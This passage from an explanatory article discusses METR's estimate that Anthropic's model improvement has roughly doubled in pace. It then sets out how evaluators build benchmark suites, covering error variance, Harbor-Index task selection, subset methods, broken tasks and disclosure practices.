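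METR's own alternative analyses gave slope ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The lowest ratio is well below the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the interval evidently omits some of the uncertainty from the analyst's choices. All the ratios are above 1, which is decent evidence that the pace increased, but the lowest implies an increase of only 10%, which would barely count as acceleration.

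Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4, also outside the interval. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the index underrated Anthropic's models shortly before October 2025, the early trend line would be too flat and the late one too steep, making 1.9 an overestimate. If rivals tune their models more, 1.4 is the less trustworthy figure, because some of the industry's measured progress would come from training for the tests. The comparison between developers also depends on the limited link between internal and external scores, which is less of a problem when tracking only Anthropic's models.

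Anthropic catching up with its rivals could explain part of the difference between the two ratios, but it can't plausibly explain all of the 1.9. For that, the company would have had to be almost a year behind its rivals in October 2025 and level with them a year later. Yet Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the longest time horizon in METR's January table.

### What the measurement leaves open

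METR's overall conclusion is more cautious than the interval around 1.9. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that opinions within METR's team differed.

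Infobae reports METR's caveat that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. If Anthropic gained 29 points a year on checkable tasks and still only 15 on everything else, the ratio would be 1.9 for an index made up entirely of checkable tasks and about 1.5 for one that weighted the two kinds equally.

METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one. If the early pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the same later pace would give a ratio of 1.6. Epoch's comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models had the same weakness.

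These uncertainties matter for a threshold set at a doubling, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Whether a threshold has been crossed depends on both the size and the cause of the acceleration. METR's guess that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is far less certain than the slope ratio.

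Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, METR reports, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the matter. METR took no payment, and thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes wishful reading of the data less likely. But readers still have to trust how METR weighed evidence they can't see.

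Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would release a report within weeks with its own analysis of its pace.

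Anthropic could make the AECI easier to check without disclosing how it trains its models. It could publish separate slope ratios for public benchmarks, internal benchmarks and each subject, along with the number of benchmarks in each group that still distinguish between its newest models. Anyone can already apply the method to public scores, but the slope ratio of 1.9 depends on internal benchmarks and on models that nobody outside the company can run.

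## How evaluators choose a suite for tracking progress

Few evaluators have hundreds of internal benchmarks, as Anthropic does. Most can afford a certain number of test answers and have to decide whether to add benchmarks, add questions to the existing ones or run the same questions again. If the benchmarks share no errors, the error variance of their mean score is

specific variance / k + question variance / (kn) + run variance / (knr)

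The specific variance comes from a model's strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks. The question variance comes from the choice of questions, and the run variance comes from randomness in the model's answers. Adding benchmarks reduces all three. Adding questions doesn't reduce the specific variance, and adding runs reduces only the run variance.

Suppose an evaluator can run 4,000 questions once each. The benchmark-specific standard deviation is 5 points, and question and run noise together have a standard deviation of 45 points per question, which is about right for a model that answers 72% of them correctly. Four benchmarks of 1,000 questions then give an error of 2.6 points, and forty benchmarks of 100 questions give an error of 1.1 points. Question and run noise contributes the same amount in both cases because the total number of questions is the same.

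The next table starts from a smaller suite and shows three ways to double the number of answers, assuming that half of the noise variance comes from the choice of questions and half from the randomness of the answers.

| Suite | Answers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 benchmarks × 100 questions × 1 run | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 20 benchmarks × 100 questions × 1 run | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 benchmarks × 200 questions × 1 run | 2,000 | 1.9 |
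| 10 benchmarks × 100 questions × 2 runs | 2,000 | 2.0 |

Rerunning questions is more worthwhile than adding new ones when no more good questions exist or, as Wang's results suggest, when the evaluator wants to compare two models on the same questions.

### When fewer, larger benchmarks are better

The formula leaves out the cost of setting up a benchmark, which can be high for tests of agents. Let F be the cost of setting up one benchmark divided by the cost of running one question. With the variances above, the best number of questions per benchmark is 9√F. If setting up a benchmark costs as much as running 100 questions, the best number is 90, and if it costs as much as running 10,000, the best number is 900.

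If setting up each benchmark costs as much as 1,000 questions, the budget for four benchmarks of 1,000 questions each would also cover six of about 330 each. Switching to six would reduce the error only from 2.6 to 2.3 points, so an evaluator might reasonably keep the four.

Shared software can reduce the set-up work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs one connection for each benchmark and one for each scaffold. Linking 54 benchmarks to four scaffolds then takes 58 connections, instead of the 216 needed to link every pair separately.

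Small benchmarks may also be worse than large ones. In the 4,000-question example, the forty small benchmarks lose their advantage if their specific standard deviation is 16 points instead of 5. They also lose it if all forty share an error of only 2.4 points. An evaluator who used one language model to write the forty benchmarks and another to grade them could easily introduce an error of that size.

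### What Epoch AI admits to its index

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These aims partly conflict. A widely used benchmark has scores for many models, which helps place old and new models on the same scale, but developers also have more reason to optimise for it. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones.

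Practical limits also affect which benchmarks evaluators choose. Epoch leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. It chose GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 as the first benchmarks to run itself partly because they were convenient. For tests that would be too expensive to run, it uses outside results and gives priority to rigorous evaluations of economically valuable work.

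The first version of Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, far fewer than the current version.

Even the number fifteen depends on how one counts. The UK AI Security Institute has a suite of hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty, and Epoch entered each level as a separate benchmark, which brings the total to at least 18. Separate entries make some sense, because the easy levels can distinguish between weak models and the hard levels between strong ones. But the four levels come from one institute and have the same format, so their errors are probably more alike than those of four unrelated benchmarks.

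### How Harbor-Index reduced 6,627 tasks to 82

Shi and colleagues had a much larger pool of 6,627 tasks in 54 benchmarks to choose from. They ran eight models on the whole pool, each with two scaffolds and three attempts per task, which cost more than $300,000. One scaffold, Terminus-2, was the same for every model, and the other came from the model's developer.

To look for redundancy among the 54 benchmarks, they built a set one benchmark at a time, always adding the one least correlated with those already in the set. After twelve, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the twelve. They conclude that about twelve well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent signal in the 54.

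That conclusion is too strong for an evaluator who wants a precise index. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained, and a benchmark that largely agrees with another can still reduce the index's error if their errors differ. The procedure also favours noisy benchmarks, because noise lowers correlations. Three of the twelve benchmarks (CodePDE, SLDBench and CyberGym) had ten or fewer tasks in this evaluation, and CodePDE, with five, ranked first.

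ResearchCodeBench, another of the twelve, was also the hardest benchmark to predict from the others. All five GPT and Gemini models scored below 1% on it with Terminus-2 and between 42% and 87% with their developers' scaffolds. Much of its apparently unique signal therefore reflects whether the scaffold works on this benchmark rather than a separate ability of the models.

Within single benchmarks, three tasks were enough to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of the 16 model-scaffold combinations with a mean correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks are alike, and 0.75 for CyberGym, whose tasks are more varied. But Shi and colleagues picked the three tasks that best matched the full benchmark on these same 16 combinations, so the result is optimistic. With only 16 data points, the best of 100 irrelevant tasks would typically have a correlation of about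 0.6 with the full benchmark by chance.

Harbor-Index contains 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks, selected without using these correlations. The selection started with the 1,311 tasks on which three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. An AI auditor reduced these to 307. Human reviewers then chose 100 and repaired or dropped the faulty ones, which left the final 82.

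It is unclear how well the ranking on Harbor-Index's 82 tasks matches the ranking on the full pool of 6,627. Shi and colleagues tested nine models on Harbor-Index and eight on the full pool, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both groups, so the two rankings can't be compared.

The index is cheap to run but not very precise. A full run with GPT-5.5 and its developer's scaffold cost $178. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7%, a gap of 7.3 points, or six tasks. If the two results were independent, the gap's standard error would be about 6.7 points, nearly as large as the gap. Six weaker models solved between two and eight tasks each, too few to rank them reliably.

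Selecting tasks that current models fail also biases a measure of progress. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally capable, each solves half of a pool of tasks, and their successes are independent. On the tasks that the older model failed, it scores 0% and the newer one scores 50%. Real models fail many of the same tasks, so the bias should be smaller, but a chart that started with the three models used for filtering would still exaggerate their successors' improvement. An evaluator can avoid this by filtering with models that won't appear on the chart.

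### Choosing questions by past results

Researchers have also tried to shorten benchmarks while keeping the scores the same. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject. The influential 2024 method tinyBenchmarks groups questions by how earlier models answered them, tests a new model on a few representative questions from each group, and estimates its full score from the results. Metabench, from the same period, selects informative questions from several benchmarks together.

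*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods with a random choice of questions on 70 benchmarks. It also proposes BestRand, which draws many random subsets, tests a few cheap models on a larger pool, and keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. The table shows the average error in a model's estimated score, in percentage points, over subsets containing 2% to 50% of the questions.

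| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| Random subset | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |

On average, tinyBenchmarks did slightly worse than random choice. *Zipbench* (2026) claims that its own subsets consistently beat random ones, but in this comparison their advantage is small and disappears at some subset sizes. These results deserve some caution because the inventors of a rival method ran the tests. The linear form of SparseEval, a competing method, had an error of about 20 points whether it used 2% or 50% of the questions, so the set-up may not have suited it.

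The errors from using a random subset also harm a ranking less than the averages suggest, because nearly all models score too high if the subset is easy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each model's results have a standard deviation of 45 points across questions, and any two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Using a random tenth of the questions would then typically shift all scores together by about 3 points. The shift doesn't affect the ranking when every model takes the same subset, but it creates a false jump or drop in the trend if older models took the full benchmark and newer ones take only the subset.

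Methods that rely on past results have a more serious weakness when models improve. Ling, Lin and colleagues warn that these methods' advantage may shrink when new models are much stronger than the old ones. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictions from subsets became much worse for models stronger than those already seen. These stronger models matter most for a frontier trend.

One reason is that these methods may discard questions that only stronger models can solve. For example, all 16 combinations of model and scaffold had the same score on 731 of the 6,627 tasks in the Harbor pool, so past results gave no reason to keep those tasks.

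The same problem arises when an evaluator skips whole benchmarks and predicts their scores from others. *SimBA* (2025) tested such predictions on a held-out fifth of its models and found that they generally improved as the number of benchmarks grew, with diminishing returns. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), the error varied about 40-fold across 84 models, so a low average error doesn't ensure an accurate prediction for an unusual model. Testing the method on models released after those it was fitted to is a better check than holding out models at random. Hardy and colleagues' method for shortening agent tests carries less of this risk because it keeps all nine benchmarks and runs fewer tasks from each.

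### Flawed tasks and the count of benchmarks

A larger suite can be less precise than a smaller one if the added benchmarks have much larger errors. Adding a tenth benchmark to a plain mean of nine makes the mean less precise if the tenth's error variance is more than about twice that of each of the others. For example, if the nine benchmarks have an error of 5.4 points each, adding a tenth with an error of 8 points or more reduces precision.

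Flaws are common among hard tasks. Across more than 30 benchmarks, Harbor-Index's human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. On four tasks from GAIA2, a test of agents in simulated apps, the simulation never produced the events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. A task from SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, required exact labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail.

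The share of broken tasks among all tasks can be much lower than a third, because a filter for difficulty keeps every task that is impossible to solve. If 5% of the original 6,627 tasks were impossible, they would make up about 25% of the 1,311 tasks that remained after filtering. Evaluators who replace saturated tests with harder ones should therefore expect the share of broken tasks to rise unless they check each task.

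Flaws can also make a benchmark too easy. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Aleithan and colleagues of SWE-bench, from which SWE-bench Verified was later drawn. In the audit, roughly a third of the successful repairs traced to solutions that had leaked into the problem description, and a similar share passed only because the tests were too weak to catch a wrong repair. When other researchers strengthened the tests, the order of models on the leaderboard changed.

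Automated checks can make a review practical. The AI auditor for Harbor-Index read the instructions, the grading code and the records of several attempts before it judged a task. On 74 tasks, its verdicts matched those of a second auditor, which used a different model, 89% of the time. But two models can agree and both be wrong, and the people who reviewed the remaining 307 tasks still rejected most of them.

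An evaluator who can't repair a benchmark can partly compensate by lowering the score that counts as perfect. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's code, but its developers estimate that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws. Epoch AI therefore set the maximum at 65%, so a raw score of 40% counts as 62%. Epoch's results hardly changed with any maximum of 50% or more. For CyberGym, Epoch set the maximum at 95% because about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague, but it suspects that this correction is too small.

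### Matching the suite to the claim

A broad suite is best for claims about general capability, but it can hide differences that matter for narrower claims. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models scored higher on the software index than on the general one. They scored lower on mathematics, although the gap was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Adding ten software benchmarks to a general suite will therefore tend to raise Claude models relative to their rivals.

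A suite can be too broad even within one field. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the April version of Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of its benchmarks test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, not whether it can find them. There was no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code, so Epoch looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

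The companies had also begun to spend far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting weaknesses, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear. Twenty more benchmarks for exploiting weaknesses would have narrowed the interval around the seven-month estimate, but would not have helped show whether Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding weaknesses.

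### Old, new and private tests

Evaluators need new tests because old ones saturate. In Shi and colleagues' pool, the best models scored above 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks. Early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 also relied on nearly saturated tests, and some used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was actually close to GPT-5.5. The gap became clear after evaluators ran the April version on newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

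If an evaluator replaces most of the suite at once, as Artificial Analysis has done, readers can't easily tell a change in the models from a change in the tests. Keeping a core of benchmarks fixed for several years lets readers separate the two. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model's expected score rises from 10% to 90% over 22 ECI points, which takes about a year and a half if the best models improve by 14 points a year. WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, could stay useful for almost four years.

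The core therefore needs some benchmarks that are still almost too hard for current models and some that cover a wide range of difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a wide range has the drawback of leaving fewer questions at each level. The evaluator can add newer tests beside the core and run them on several older models before retiring any benchmark.

Private tests reduce the risk that models have trained on the questions, but outsiders can't check them, and they may have results for only a few models. For example, the security company XBOW published results for only six frontier models on its internal benchmark, and Epoch had to read the scores off a chart and couldn't confirm further details. A suite with both public and private tests is probably the best choice, since a model that leads on public tests but not on similar private ones may have trained on the public questions.

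Evaluators can also publish only part of a test. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI shows models' full answers only on ten public questions. It publishes the logs of most other tests but blocks automated visitors to reduce the risk that the answers end up in training data.

### Equal or fitted weights

Fitted weights improve precision only slightly. Suppose five benchmarks have independent errors of 4 points and five have independent errors of 6. An equally weighted mean of all ten has an error of 1.6 points, and the best possible weights reduce it to 1.5. A fitted scale is necessary when models have scores on different benchmarks. If every model has a score on every benchmark, equal weights are easier to explain and nearly as precise, though the scores must still be on comparable scales.

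A fit also gives less weight to a benchmark that disagrees with the rest, whether it is noisy or measures something unusual. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks' correlations with the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. If the benchmark at 0.46 measures exactly what a claim is about, its low weight is a mistake, and the evaluator should set the weight by hand or report the benchmark's score separately.

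### What a report should disclose

A report on progress should list every benchmark with its version, weight, test settings and the source of its scores. It should also mark which benchmarks share questions, software or a grader, so that readers can tell whether four entries are separate tests or four levels of the same test.

It should also give each model's coverage: which benchmarks the model was tested on, and how many of its scores were far enough from 0% and 100% to be informative. Missing results can matter. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the April version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch couldn't include this result in its index because the institute hadn't published the model's average progress through the attack. A coverage table would let readers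 see that the index lacks a result on which the model did unusually well.

The evaluator should then leave out each benchmark in turn and report how the main results change. These results also give an error bar. For a mean of k equally weighted benchmarks with independent errors, the standard error is √(k − 1) times the standard deviation of the k leave-one-out results. For example, if one model's lead over another has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across ten such results, the standard error of the lead is 1.5 points. The raw spread would be far too small as an error bar, as it was with Anthropic's random 80% subsets. The evaluator should leave out related benchmarks together, such as the four levels of hacking challenges.

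Finally, the report should show the trend on the fixed core next to the trend on the full suite, using the same models and dates for both. If the slope ratio is 1.2 on the core and 1.8 on the full suite, most of the apparent acceleration depends on the newer tests. The evaluator has to show that the core is saturated or too narrow before presenting 1.8 as the better estimate. METR published time horizons on both of its task suites for seven models, so readers can make this comparison.
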